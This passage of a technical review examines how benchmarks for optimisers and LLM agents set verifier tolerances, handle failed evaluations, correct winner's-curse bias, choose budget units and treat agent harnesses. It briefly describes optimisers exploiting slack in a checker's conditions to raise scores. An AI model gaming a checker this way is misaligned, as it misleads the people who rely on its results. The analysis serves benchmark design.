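Slack in the checker favours some methods over others. A numerical optimiser that takes the checker's conditions as its constraints tends to use all the overlap they permit, because overlap raises the score, while a program that builds a packing by exact geometry gains nothing. A benchmark can remove this advantage by shrinking the radii until the packing satisfies every condition exactly, and only then scoring it. Wang and colleagues describe this correction as a simple way to turn a packing found with slack into a result for the exact task.

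Comparing methods requires a second tolerance for deciding when two scores tie. Gideoni and colleagues use the default settings of a standard function in Python's NumPy library, which treats numbers as equal if they differ by less than about one part in 100,000. For circle packing, the threshold is about 0.000026, so ShinkaEvolve's 2.63598 beats the 2.63590 of their simple batch method, but 2.635983 and 2.635978 would tie. For another geometry problem, where lower is better, 12.88926 and 12.88923 also tie. This rule is sensible for judging search methods, because two methods may reach the same solution with different rounding errors. A mathematician who wants the best proven bound would use an exact check and count any improvement.

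### What to do when a candidate has no score

A checker can always determine whether a circle packing is valid, but evaluations of engineering designs often fail to complete. A wing in WingBench gets a score only if the software builds a mesh and the airflow solver then succeeds at three speeds. At each speed, the lift has to be within 0.02 of the target and nearly steady, the wing's angle to the airflow has to be between −10 and 25 degrees, and the ratio of lift to drag has to be above 0 and at most 40. The score is the geometric mean of the three lift-to-drag ratios.

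Of 6,629 evaluation requests, 4,009 returned no score. In 557 cases, a quality check rejected the mesh, and in 2,173 the meshing process stopped without producing a usable one. Another 1,251 requests ended in timeouts or errors during the airflow simulation, and 28 failed in other ways.

These failures are mostly repeatable. Yang and colleagues found that in 800 of the 809 cases where the benchmark had evaluated the same wing for the same task more than once, the runs agreed on whether the wing was valid. But the failures also depend on the procedure. When the researchers re-meshed 1,913 shapes that had failed at the meshing stage, 605 produced an acceptable mesh with 129 layers of cells, compared with only one at the original 81. "Invalid" in WingBench therefore means that this procedure could not evaluate the wing, not that the wing could not fly. Yang and colleagues kept the original grades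 because an acceptable mesh does not guarantee a successful simulation and new settings would create a new version of the benchmark.

A verifier also has to distinguish a candidate's failure from its own. Ten requests in the agent study failed because the grading service broke down before any simulation began, and the runner counted them against the agents, contrary to the benchmark's rules. Yang and colleagues later evaluated the five wings in those requests. Three got valid scores, one of them higher than the best score its agent had found in the whole run.

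Many optimisation programs need a number for every candidate, so failures are usually given a low score. That score can decide how methods rank. At WingBench's highest lift setting, one version of CMA-ES picks its 32 test wings from a list made before any simulation. After 32 simulations, its recommended wing was valid in five of ten runs, with an average ratio of 32.12 in those five. A version of differential evolution, another classical algorithm, recommended a valid wing in all ten runs, with an average of 27.05. CMA-ES averages 16.1 and loses if a failure counts as 0, but averages 28.6 and wins if a failure counts as 25, with a tie at about 22.

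WingBench avoids the choice by reporting the rate of valid recommendations and the average quality of the valid ones separately. A reader needs both. At the middle lift setting, the same version of CMA-ES has a slightly better average than one that adapts to its simulation results, 33.22 compared with 33.04. But its average covers only the four runs that produced a valid recommendation, while the adaptive version produced one in all ten.

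During the search, the runner also reports the type of each failure to the method, which can use that information in any way. SMAC3 gives every failure the same penalty. The adaptive baselines count a rejected shape as full evidence that similar shapes will fail, and an inconclusive outcome as half as much. A verifier that returned only a penalty would force every method to treat all failures the same way, as SMAC3 does. Whether a failure should also use up part of the budget is a separate decision.

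### Grading a recommendation in private

The formula in *Frontier-Eng* automatically scores a method by its best valid candidate. WingBench instead requires each method to choose one wing to submit, and gives that wing a held-out grade, a score computed outside the search and never returned to the method during the run.

Choosing a wing is a separate skill from finding one. In 30 long runs by open-ended agents, the last wing the agent named was valid in 28 runs but was the best valid wing of the run in only 20. The baselines recommend their best valid wing once they have one. Before that, they have to recommend an untested design, and only 62 of the 493 baseline recommendations that needed a new simulation received a score.

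### Verifiers that can answer "unknown"

Yang and colleagues also record how conclusive each failure was. Of the agents' 1,336 requests, 426 returned no complete score, and only 54 of those were conclusive failures. In another 218, some of the three airflow simulations gave usable results, and in the remaining 154, none did but the cause was unclear.

In AgentProofBench, a checking program may answer Pass, Fail or Unknown, and the benchmark records an Error if the program crashes, returns malformed output or exceeds its limits. Unknown and Error earn no credit, so a program cannot improve its accuracy by declining to judge hard cases, but the benchmark counts them separately from wrong answers. In 96 tests where work that had once been correct no longer met the requirements, programs written by one model wrongly passed the work five times, answered Unknown twice and ended in an Error twice.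 The five wrong passes are the most serious for someone using such a program, because an Unknown can go to a human for review.

A checker can also reject correct work. In another experiment, Ning and colleagues let an agent deliver its work only if a checking program passed it. The programs held back 17 results, 13 of which were correct.

For a benchmark that reports the best valid score, Unknown has the same immediate effect as Fail, since neither can raise the maximum. Recording Unknown results separately lets readers calculate how much the benchmark's results might change under a better verifier, as with WingBench's range of 34 to 54 percent.

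### Why the best of many noisy scores is too high

If a verifier's scores contain random error, the highest-scoring candidate in a run was probably both good and lucky. The more candidates a method submits, the more luck is likely to have raised its top score.

Suppose the score from a single evaluation is normally distributed around the candidate's true score, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Method 1 submits 10 candidates, each with a true score of 51, and Method 2 submits 100, each with a true score of 50. The table gives each method's expected best measured score when the verifier evaluates each candidate once, and when it averages 4 or 16 independent evaluations.

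| Method | True score | Candidates | 1 evaluation | 4 evaluations | 16 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 10 | 54.1 | 52.5 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 55.0 | 52.5 | 51.3 |

When each candidate is evaluated once, the worse method wins by almost a point. With four evaluations per candidate the methods tie, and with 16 the better method leads, though both scores are still too high. Limiting the number of evaluations would keep the two methods from submitting such different numbers of candidates, but limiting dollars or hours would not, because a method whose candidates take less money or time to produce can submit more of them.

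*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for this effect. If a method tests K candidates on fresh test cases and keeps the one with the best measured score, that score is too high by an average of:

(1 − h²)·σ·κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² is the fraction of their variance that comes from real differences between candidates. κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. In the table, all of a method's candidates are equally good, so h² is 0 and the error for 10 candidates is 2 × 1.54, or 3.1 points. If real differences contributed as much variance as noise, σ would rise to 2.8 and h² to 0.5, and the error would fall to 2.2 points. The error is therefore largest late in a search, when the remaining candidates are nearly equal.

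Accepting only apparent improvements can make the bias worse. If a change lowers a program's true score by 1 point and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the change will look like an improvement about 16 percent of the time. In those cases, the measured effect is too high by 1.53 points on average, so a loss of 1 point looks like a gain of about half a point.

Gideoni and colleagues found this bias in practice. They studied automated searches for programs that call a small language model several times to answer questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. The searches tested each program three times on 30 questions from 2024 and kept the best programs. On the 2025 questions, the chosen programs' accuracy fell by more than 10 percent, whereas the accuracy of simple hand-written programs that take a majority vote among several answers fell by about 5 percent. The later questions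 were probably harder, which would explain the part of the fall that both groups share. When the researchers retested the chosen programs ten times on the 2024 questions, the programs' accuracy was also lower than first reported.

Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation to half a percentage point would take more than 60 tests per question, over 20 times the usual number. By the same arithmetic, three tests leave a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 equally good programs would look about 5 points better than it is. To reduce the number of tests, they recommend testing every program briefly and retesting only the promising ones. This helped repeated sampling choose a better program, which roughly matched but did not beat a majority vote among ten answers.

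Fixed seeds make results reproducible but don't solve the problem, because a candidate that happens to suit those seeds keeps its advantage in every repetition. Errors that aren't random can also favor the same candidate every time. For example, one WingBench agent used the surrogate to choose a wing with a predicted ratio of 35.70, but the simulation gave 33.15.

An unbiased final score requires a new evaluation, with seeds or test cases not used in the search. WingBench reuses the earlier result when a method recommends a wing it has already simulated. This is reasonable because repeated simulations almost always agree and each one takes a lot of computation. With a noisy verifier, reusing the result would make a score that was high by luck the held-out grade.

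## The interaction budget: what is counted and who pays for failures

Retesting a candidate to reduce the effect of luck on its score means running the verifier again, and many benchmarks limit verifier runs. WingBench does not count the grading of recommendations against the method's budget. If a benchmark counted every retest against the search budget, there would be less retesting. So far the budget B has been a number of steps, but a protocol also has to define a step and decide what happens when a step produces no score.

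### What each unit leaves free

A limit in one unit lets a method spend as much as it likes in the others.

| Unit | Methods it favours | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier calls | Those that compute a lot between submissions | Model calls, code execution, any search inside a candidate |
| Search iterations | Those that do more in each iteration | Model calls and candidates per iteration |
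| Rollouts | Those with long prompts and long reasoning | Tokens per rollout, local computing |
| Tokens | Those that use a large model sparingly, and numerical optimisers | Price per token, local computing |
| Dollars | Those with cheap models or short prompts | Elapsed time |
| Wall-clock time | Those that run in parallel on fast machines | Total computing and its cost |

AgenticBBO-Bench, which Chen and colleagues built to compare numerical optimisers with agents, counts only verifier calls, meaning evaluations of the objective, towards the budget. It doesn't count model inference, code execution, tool calls or validity checks. This suits problems in which testing a candidate takes far more resources than choosing it, such as the wing designs of Yang and colleagues. In the 32-simulation runs of their open-ended agent, model calls cost about $2.40 per run, while the recorded simulation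 time was about 1,400 processor-core hours.

Methods with the same cap on surrogate estimates can use different numbers of them. The four baselines with access to WingBench's surrogate used all of their 4,096 estimates, while the open-ended agent used 1,989 on average and only 116 in one run.

In circle packing, by contrast, the checker runs almost instantly. Gideoni and colleagues put the checker's code in the prompt and let each candidate program run for up to five minutes, so a program can test very many packings before it returns one. A cap on verifier calls would limit how many programs a method writes, but hardly limit how many packings it tries.

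"Iteration" is the least informative unit. Gideoni and colleagues compared 75 generations of ShinkaEvolve with 30 of ADAS, an earlier system in which a language model designs agents, but ADAS may have used more evaluations. It may re-evaluate a program while debugging it, so its 30 generations can include up to 90 evaluations, whereas only about 60 of ShinkaEvolve's 75 produced a program that could be evaluated.

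Methods that are matched on one well-defined unit can still differ greatly in the others. Yang and colleagues ran the same language model in three ways: as an open-ended agent, as one that also writes a reflection after each result, and as one that drafts several plans and follows the best. The table shows what each used for its first four simulations. All columns except the last are totals over 30 runs.

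| Agent | Model calls | Tokens without cache (millions) | Tokens with cache (millions) | Model cost | Minutes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 5,946 | 9.4 | 928 | $17.07 | 31 |
| Planning | 7,096 | 11.6 | 911 | $18.12 | 25 |
| Reflection | 8,824 | 25.2 | 1,137 | $27.93 | 31 |

The minutes cover the agent's own session, including its tools and code. All three agents made the same number of simulation requests, but the reflecting agent cost 64 percent more than the open-ended one. The planning agent made more model calls than the open-ended agent but took less time. It used about a quarter more tokens than the open-ended agent if text the provider had cached from earlier calls is excluded, and nearly the same number if that text is included. Token records are missing for a few planning and reflection sessions, so the totals for those two agents are slightly low.

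Rollouts also differ in price. In Gideoni and colleagues' mathematical experiments, 2,000 programs from repeated sampling cost about as much as 1,200 from the batch method, $25 to $30 on most problems, because the batch method's prompts include earlier programs. A limit on rollouts would therefore have favoured the batch method more than their $20 limit did.

Dollars are the closest thing to a common unit, but the number of generations a dollar buys depends on the settings. Lange and colleagues spent about $12 on a circle-packing run of 150 generations, or 12.5 generations per dollar. Gideoni and colleagues got 500 to 800 generations of the same method for $20, mainly by capping the model's reasoning at 1,024 tokens per call. They report a rate of about 50 generations per dollar, but their counts give 25 to 40.

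A time limit favors methods that can work in parallel. The two simple methods needed one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve needed about ten because each of its steps must wait for the previous one to finish. A time limit also makes hardware part of the budget. Gideoni and colleagues gave every method 24 hours, one graphics card of a stated type and 12 processor cores for machine-learning competitions.

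None of these units covers work done before the run. Gideoni and colleagues adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings because the defaults were not competitive with the simple methods. They argue that such tuning should count towards a method's budget, since a method tuned on a problem can look more efficient there than it is. A runner can enforce a limit during a run, as VeRO's does for evaluations, but it cannot track earlier experiments, so the accounting depends on researchers disclosing them.

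### Who pays when a candidate fails

AgenticBBO-Bench checks each candidate before evaluating the objective and returns invalid ones to the agent for revision without counting them against the budget, whereas *Frontier-Eng* counts an invalid candidate as a step. When Gideoni and colleagues limited repeated sampling to 50 agent designs, they also did not count programs that failed to compile.

Whether failed requests count against the budget matters most where failures are common. In WingBench, 60.5 percent of all evaluation requests returned no score. At that rate, a method with a budget of 32 requests gets about 13 scores if failures count, and it would need about 81 requests to get 32 scores.

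But methods fail at very different rates, so the rule affects them unequally. The next table is calculated from the success rates during the search at WingBench's middle lift setting, assuming these rates would hold in a longer run.

| Method | Requests that return a score | Scores seen in 32 requests | Requests needed for 32 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES that adapts to simulation results | 77% | 25 | 42 |
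| Open-ended agent | 70% | 22 | 46 |
| Differential evolution | 62% | 20 | 52 |
| SMAC3 | 28% | 9 | 114 |
| CMA-ES without feedback | 26% | 8 | 123 |

If failed requests count toward the budget, the adaptive version of CMA-ES gets three times as much information about wing quality as the version without feedback. If they don't count, both versions get 32 scores, but the version without feedback makes three times as many requests. Counting failures seems right for this task, because an engineer who submits an impossible shape still has to wait for the software to reject it, and learning to avoid such shapes is part of the skill being tested.

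Counting each failure as one request measures that wait only roughly. More than 1,500 of the baselines' requests ended when the meshing program crashed, typically after about two minutes, whereas a wing that gets through meshing and all three airflow simulations can take up to six and a half hours. Recorded computing time averaged 37 core-hours per evaluation for adaptive CMA-ES and 15 for the version without feedback. A budget in core-hours would therefore have allowed the version without feedback, which fails more often, to make more than twice as many requests as adaptive CMA-ES.

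Free revision makes sense when a check that takes little compute can find the fault. If an agent leaves out a bracket, counting that as a full evaluation punishes a harmless slip. But free revision helps language models more than classical optimisers, which rarely produce a malformed list of numbers. It can also give away information, because an agent with unlimited free checks can map the boundary of the permitted region before it uses any of its budget. In circle packing, a method can add up the radii itself and needs the evaluator only to check validity, so free validity checks would make the budget meaningless. A reasonable compromise is to allow free format checks, but to count any check that runs the simulator or tests the task's hard constraints against the budget.

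The protocol also needs a rule for repeated candidates. In WingBench, a method that submits the same wing twice gets the recorded result back, and the second request still counts against its budget, while a repeated surrogate estimate does not. When the grading service broke down, one agent submitted the same wing five times and lost five requests without learning anything about the wing. If the verifier is noisy, a repeat provides new information, so counting it is easier to justify.

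### What extra steps bought in Frontier-Eng

After choosing a unit for the budget, a designer still has to choose its size. To see what longer runs achieve, Chi and colleagues ran OpenEvolve with one proposer model, GPT-OSS-120B, for 500 steps on each of their 47 tasks, and recorded every step that improved the best score. The frequency of improvements fell roughly as 1/t, where t is the step number. Most came in the first 30 steps or so, and the median task had seven in all. The k-th improvement on a task was about 1/k the size of the first. Chi and colleagues conclude that steps beyond about 50 to 100 bring almost nothing.

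If improvements arrive at a rate of c/t at step t, the expected number between steps a and b is about c·ln(b/a). Every doubling of the budget therefore adds the same expected number, about 0.69·c, whether the run grows from 50 steps to 100 or from 250 to 500. Late improvements may be tiny, but they can still determine which of two close methods is ahead.

The 1/t pattern does not show that OpenEvolve learns from its history, because a method that drew every candidate independently from one fixed distribution would produce the same pattern. Each of the first t candidates would be equally likely to be the best, so the t-th would be the best so far with probability 1/t. In 500 draws, the expected number of new bests is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/500, or about 6.8, very close to the median that Chi and colleagues observed. They fixed the exponent at −1 before fitting the curve, so the fit shows that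 1/t describes the data fairly well, but not that it does so better than a slightly different power.

Their next experiment gives better evidence that history matters. On ten of the tasks, they divided 256 steps among several independent chains and kept the best result. They scaled the scores so that 1.00 is the best any configuration achieved on a task.

| Parallel chains | Steps per chain | Average scaled score |
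|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 128 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.91 |

If the steps were independent draws, dividing them among chains would make no difference on average. The drop to 0.91 suggests that a chain needs some length to build on its earlier results. Chi and colleagues summarise the result as depth dominating width, which is stronger than the upper rows support. The results for one, two and four chains are within 0.01 of one another, a gap too small to mean much with one search framework, one model and ten tasks. The experiment also divides the steps among copies of a single method, so it does not test splitting a budget among different methods.

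The best way to divide the budget also depends on the unit it is measured in. Four chains run in parallel take about a quarter of the time of one long chain and do 0.01 worse. The single chain is therefore slightly better under a limit on steps, but four chains would probably be better under a limit on hours, since each could run for longer.

### Why one budget is not enough

Methods improve at different speeds, so one that leads early can later fall behind. At WingBench's middle lift setting, the open-ended agent's recommended wings averaged 31.09 after four simulations, compared with 28.73 for adaptive CMA-ES. After 32 simulations, the two methods' best wings were level. At the highest lift setting, the agent also led after four simulations but trailed by 30.24 to 31.64 after 32. The methods had unequal data and computing, so we can't tell from these figures which searches better, but they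 show that a benchmark allowing four simulations would rank the methods differently from one allowing 32.

A slow start can have the same effect. Gideoni and colleagues plotted the chance that each simple method matches or beats ShinkaEvolve at every budget up to $20. The chance falls at first as the budget grows, which they attribute to a warm-up period in ShinkaEvolve, because it builds up its programs by editing files. When they plotted the same chance against the number of evaluated programs, the simple methods did slightly worse. Plotting both lets readers check efficiency claims in the unit they care about.

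A benchmark that wants a single number can average over the curve. Chen and colleagues convert the best objective value after each evaluation j to a quality q on a common scale, and compute:

S = 0.7 · (1/B) · Σⱼ q(y\*ⱼ) + 0.3 · q(y\*_B)

Here y\*ⱼ is the best value found in the first j new evaluations, and B is the budget. The average of these best values over the run makes up 70 percent of the score, and the final one makes up the other 30 percent. An early improvement counts for more because it raises every later term. With a budget of ten, a gain in the first evaluation has a weight of 1, while the same gain in the last has a weight of 0.07 + 0.3, or 0.37.

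Such an *anytime score* makes the result less sensitive to the stopping point, but the result still depends on it. Suppose method 1 reaches quality 0.6 immediately and never improves, while method 2 stays at 0.2 for five evaluations and then jumps to 0.8.

| Budget | Method 1, final or anytime | Method 2, final | Method 2, anytime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
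| 20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

At a budget of ten, method 2 has clearly found the better solution but loses narrowly on the anytime score. Whether that is fair depends on whether users would stop early, since only the last value matters to someone who always runs the full budget. The choice of 70 and 30 as weights is a judgment about users, much like the choice of penalties in a verifier, so a benchmark should publish the curve along with the score.

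### COCO and the number of evaluations to a target

Researchers in numerical optimisation dealt with this problem well before language model researchers did. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) describes a platform that tests black-box optimisers on mathematical functions. COCO, short for Comparing Continuous Optimizers, sets no budget. For each function, it defines a series of target values, from easy to very hard, and records the runtime, which is the number of function evaluations the algorithm needed to reach each target.

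A companion paper, *COCO: Performance Assessment* (2016), explains the choice with a graph of solution quality against evaluations. A fixed budget is a vertical line through the graph, which shows the quality each algorithm has reached by that point. A fixed target is a horizontal line, which shows how many evaluations each algorithm took to reach that quality. Hansen and colleagues prefer fixed targets because the results are easy to interpret. "Seven times faster" means the same on every function, but halving the error may be trivial on one function and extremely hard on another.

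Claims about circle packing already take this form when they give the number of evaluations a method needed to reach 2.63598. *optimize_anything* reports a rerun in which OpenEvolve had not reached that value after 200 evaluations, so in COCO's terms the rerun gives only a lower bound of 200 on OpenEvolve's runtime for this target.

For algorithms that reach a target in some runs and not in others, COCO charges the failed runs to the successful ones. It imagines restarting the algorithm until it succeeds and adds up all the evaluations. If a run succeeds with probability p, the expected total is:

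average length of a successful run + ((1 − p)/p) · average length of a failed run

If an algorithm succeeds in four runs out of ten, after 60 evaluations on average, and gives up after 100 in the other six, its expected runtime is 60 + 1.5 × 100 = 210 evaluations. An algorithm that always succeeds after 150 is faster, although it would look slower in a table of successful runs alone. COCO's suite of constrained problems also counts validity checks. According to *Benchmarking Evolutionary Algorithms For Single Objective Real-valued Constrained Optimization* (2018), its count includes evaluations of the constraints as well as of the objective.

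Because the definition includes no budget, a short run and a long one can be compared at every target that both reached. Hansen and colleagues wanted data gathered over years or even decades to be comparable without extra effort, and it largely is. The BBOB workshops, where researchers present results from the platform, began in 2009. COCO's data archive now holds results for more than 300 algorithms, over 250 of them on the original suite of 24 functions. Chen and colleagues use functions from that suite in AgenticBBO-Bench, but they fix the budget and use their own anytime score, so their results cannot be compared directly with the archive's runtimes.

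The method has two limits when the competitors are agents. First, someone has to choose the targets, which is easy when the designer knows the best possible value and harder for an open problem. Second, a benchmark can add a harder target later without changing the runtimes for existing targets, but earlier runs will have a result for the new target only if they continued far enough.

COCO also counts only function evaluations. Hansen and colleagues rejected processor time as a measure because it depends on the programming language, the coding style and the machine. They measure an algorithm's own computing only in a separate timing test, and note that researchers can usually adjust the results afterwards if that computing turns out to dominate the running time. One timing figure may be enough for a classical optimiser, which does a fairly regular amount of computing per step. An agent may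 think for a minute before one submission and for an hour before the next, so adjusting its results in a similar way would require a log of the whole run.

### How a budget ages

One objection to any fixed budget is that it will become outdated. If model prices halve, $20 buys twice as many attempts, so a new method with $20 has an advantage over an old one that had $20 two years earlier. In the notation for comparing protocols, the scores S(1, p) and S(2, p) appear to share a protocol p, but the amount of search that p allows has changed. Hardware improvements make limits in hours outdated in the same way.

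A limit on evaluations is more durable, since 32 simulations will still be the same limit for later agents. But it doesn't count inference, so a future agent could use a hundred times as much before each simulation and get better wings without a better search method. That would still be progress for an engineer limited mainly by simulation, but a researcher comparing search methods would be measuring the effect of the extra inference along with the effect of the method.

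Methods also differ in how many attempts they need. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' version of test-time training uses 512 attempts per round, so the 100-step budget that Chi and colleagues used to compare models would run out before the first round ended. The 1/t pattern suggests that OpenEvolve loses little by stopping at 100 steps, but it does not show how much a method built for 25,600 attempts would lose. A budget can also become too large. Once every method reaches the best known packing within the budget, final scores no longer separate them, and they can be compared only by how many evaluations each needed to reach it.

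Benchmarks can report results at several budgets. WingBench grades recommendations at several points in a run, so readers can pick the level closest to their own situation. But the first four simulations of a 32-simulation run are not the same as a run with a budget of four. Yang and colleagues did not tell their agents to prepare for an early stop, and adaptive CMA-ES had used only 512 of its 4,096 surrogate estimates by the fourth simulation. A method set up for four simulations might have used all its estimates by then. Testing each budget properly requires separate runs, which multiplies the computation needed.

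Reporting cost beside the score accounts for spending that a cap doesn't limit. On a five-task challenge in AgenticBBO-Bench, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 58.4, but Astra's token cost was far higher. A ranking by score alone puts Astra first, while a plot of score against cost shows that neither model dominates. Prices change, so the token counts and exact model version are worth publishing too.

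Full recorded trajectories are the most useful of these remedies if they include every resource. With a log of scores, tokens, model calls and time at each step, a later researcher can cut off an old run at any smaller budget, in any of those units, or apply new prices to it. Yang and colleagues released much of this information, but they did not record the optimisers' processor time or the computing behind the model calls for all methods, and they state that nobody can reconstruct a ranking under equal total computation from their data. A log also cannot show what an old method would have done with a larger budget, so researchers would have to run the method again to find out.

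## Whether the agent's harness belongs to the protocol or to the method

A log of tokens and tool calls records how a model behaves in one harness, the program that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and control logic. The same model may use the same budget quite differently in another harness. The harness resembles the task interface because it determines what the model sees, but it also resembles a search method because it influences what the model tries next. A benchmark can run every model in the same harness or let competitors bring their own.

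A common harness shows how models compare in that harness, but not which would do best in a harness built for it. When competitors bring their own harnesses, the benchmark compares complete systems, which is what someone choosing a product wants to know. However, a win could then come from the model, the harness or the fit between them. As with scores from two different protocols, separating these effects takes an extra run, with one of the models in the other's harness. The result can depend on which model is moved, unless switching from one harness to the other changes both models' scores by the same amount.

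Chen and colleagues argue that a benchmark of optimising agents has to evaluate the whole system, because the harness, the tools and the task information all affect the search. Yet in their five-task challenge, they ran all seven models in one harness, OpenAI's Codex. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash performed almost equally well, but of the two, only Astra ran in its own developer's harness. The result doesn't show how they would compare in a harness from DeepSeek or a third party.

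### One model with two scores

The most public dispute over this choice concerns ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number human testers needed. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, at first allowed no custom harnesses on its official leaderboard and gave every model the same system prompt. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, this was meant to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who built a harness for the task. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a known game with a handmade harness and 0 percent on an unfamiliar game.

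In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that the common harness was lowering its models' scores. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the private reasoning in the conversation, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of dropping it. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. These two scores do not show how much each setting contributed.

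ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, however, ARC Prize ran it both ways. The Standard harness has a minimal interface that is the same for all providers, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs on a set of games that the public cannot see:

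| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The choice of harness changes the score by 36 points at the highest effort and by 80 at low effort. ARC Prize's testing policy allows only one run per setting, so the order of the adapter scores means little, but luck is very unlikely to explain gaps this large. The adapter also cost 34 to 60 percent less at every effort level. The policy caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve runs cost more than that, so the stated limit was not applied.

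Even the effect of reasoning effort depends on the harness. Effort seems to matter a great deal in the standard harness, while the adapter scores all lie within about three points of one another, so close to 100 percent that extra effort can barely improve them. Scores in the standard harness still have room to rise. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's scores for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which are 100 percent with the setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. The best standard score therefore rose by 7.6 points between versions, and the best adapter score by 0.1.

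### When the agent rewrites its own harness

Some search methods change the harness during the run. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests such methods on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, with a budget of 2,000 actions. It runs three versions of VISTA, a harness designed for visual games. In the plain version, the agent keeps improving its play but cannot change the harness. In the original version, it can also revise its stored memory. In the full version, it can write new skills, tools and hooks as well. For reference, the paper also runs each model in its developer's own command-line harness.

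| Harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 44.3 | 4.6 |
| Plain VISTA | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| VISTA with evolving memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| VISTA with the whole harness open to revision | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Moving from the developer's harness to plain VISTA lowered Opus's score by one point and raised Terra's by 16.5, so a reader can't correct for the harness by subtracting the same amount from every model's score. The gap between the two models was 22 points in plain VISTA and almost 40 in the developers' harnesses. When Terra could revise its harness and Opus couldn't, Terra came within about six points of Opus.

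The comparison between plain and full VISTA is the most informative because both use the same model, starting harness and action budget. Letting the agent revise the harness raised the average score by 34 points for Opus and 17 for Terra. Opus did better on 19 of the 25 games and worse on four, and Terra did better on 18 and worse on six. On one game, Terra went from 11.8 to 100, which accounts for about a fifth of its average gain. Some of the tools the agents wrote are simple, such as one that lists what changed between two frames of the game.

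These scores are not comparable with the official ones because they come from public games and Wang and colleagues count the best score at any point in the run. VISTA's developers had already reported perfect scores on all 25 games with a newer Claude model, so the starting harness was known to suit these games. A limit on actions also does not limit model calls, so an agent that writes tools may think much more between actions. The results do not show that the agents produced a generally better harness, because each one revised its harness for a single game.

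The same team ran a second experiment on five games from EdgeBench, including the dungeon game NetHack and a theme-park simulator. The agents started in Claude Code or Codex, and each run lasted 12 hours. In one condition, a *meta agent*, which is a copy of the model, could edit the harness after every three submissions or 120 minutes. The average best score over two runs rose from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. This evidence is weaker because the theme park alone accounted for about 70 percent of GPT-5.4's total gain, and that model did slightly worse on two of the five games. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, revising the harness did not beat simpler ways of using the same budget.

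A protocol that fixes the harness throughout the run prevents methods like these from making the changes being tested. It can instead fix only the starting harness and treat every later change as part of the search, as Wang and colleagues did with VISTA. A score of 77.5 is then a result for the method "Opus 4.8, starting from plain VISTA, with permission to revise it".

### The training recipe in architecture search

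Researchers in neural architecture search met this problem before language-model agents existed. Their algorithms look for a good arrangement of layers and connections in a neural network. Researchers have to train the chosen network to measure the result, and the training recipe plays a role similar to that of an agent's harness. Research groups often published a new search method together with a new recipe.

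Antoine Yang, Pedro Esperança and Fabio Carlucci (2020), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, compared eight search methods on five image datasets. Because the methods used different search spaces and recipes, they measured each one against random architectures from its own space, trained with its own recipe:

relative improvement = 100 · (accuracy of the architecture found − average accuracy of random ones) / average accuracy of random ones

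Suppose a new method reaches 97 percent accuracy where an older one reached 95. If random architectures trained with the new recipe average 96.8 percent, the new method's relative improvement over them is only 0.2 percent, and nearly all of the apparent progress came from the recipe or the search space. Many of the eight methods struggled to beat the random average by a significant margin. In further experiments on one popular search space, the tricks in the training recipe affected reported accuracy the most.

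Another remedy was to fix the training recipe. For NAS-Bench-101 (2019), Chris Ying, Aaron Klein and colleagues trained about 423,000 architectures in the same way and published the results, so a search method can look up an accuracy instead of training a network. NAS-Bench-201 (2020), by Xuanyi Dong and Yi Yang, covers 15,625 architectures on three datasets. Such tables let researchers compare search methods with little compute and isolate the search method completely. But a method that designs the architecture and the recipe together cannot be tested this way, and a ranking may not hold under a different recipe. A common harness for agents has the same strengths and weaknesses.

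The random baseline is easier to apply to agents than the lookup table is. A group that publishes a search method with a new harness can also run repeated sampling in that harness. If repeated sampling does as well, the performance is due to the harness or the model.

### Separate divisions for separate questions

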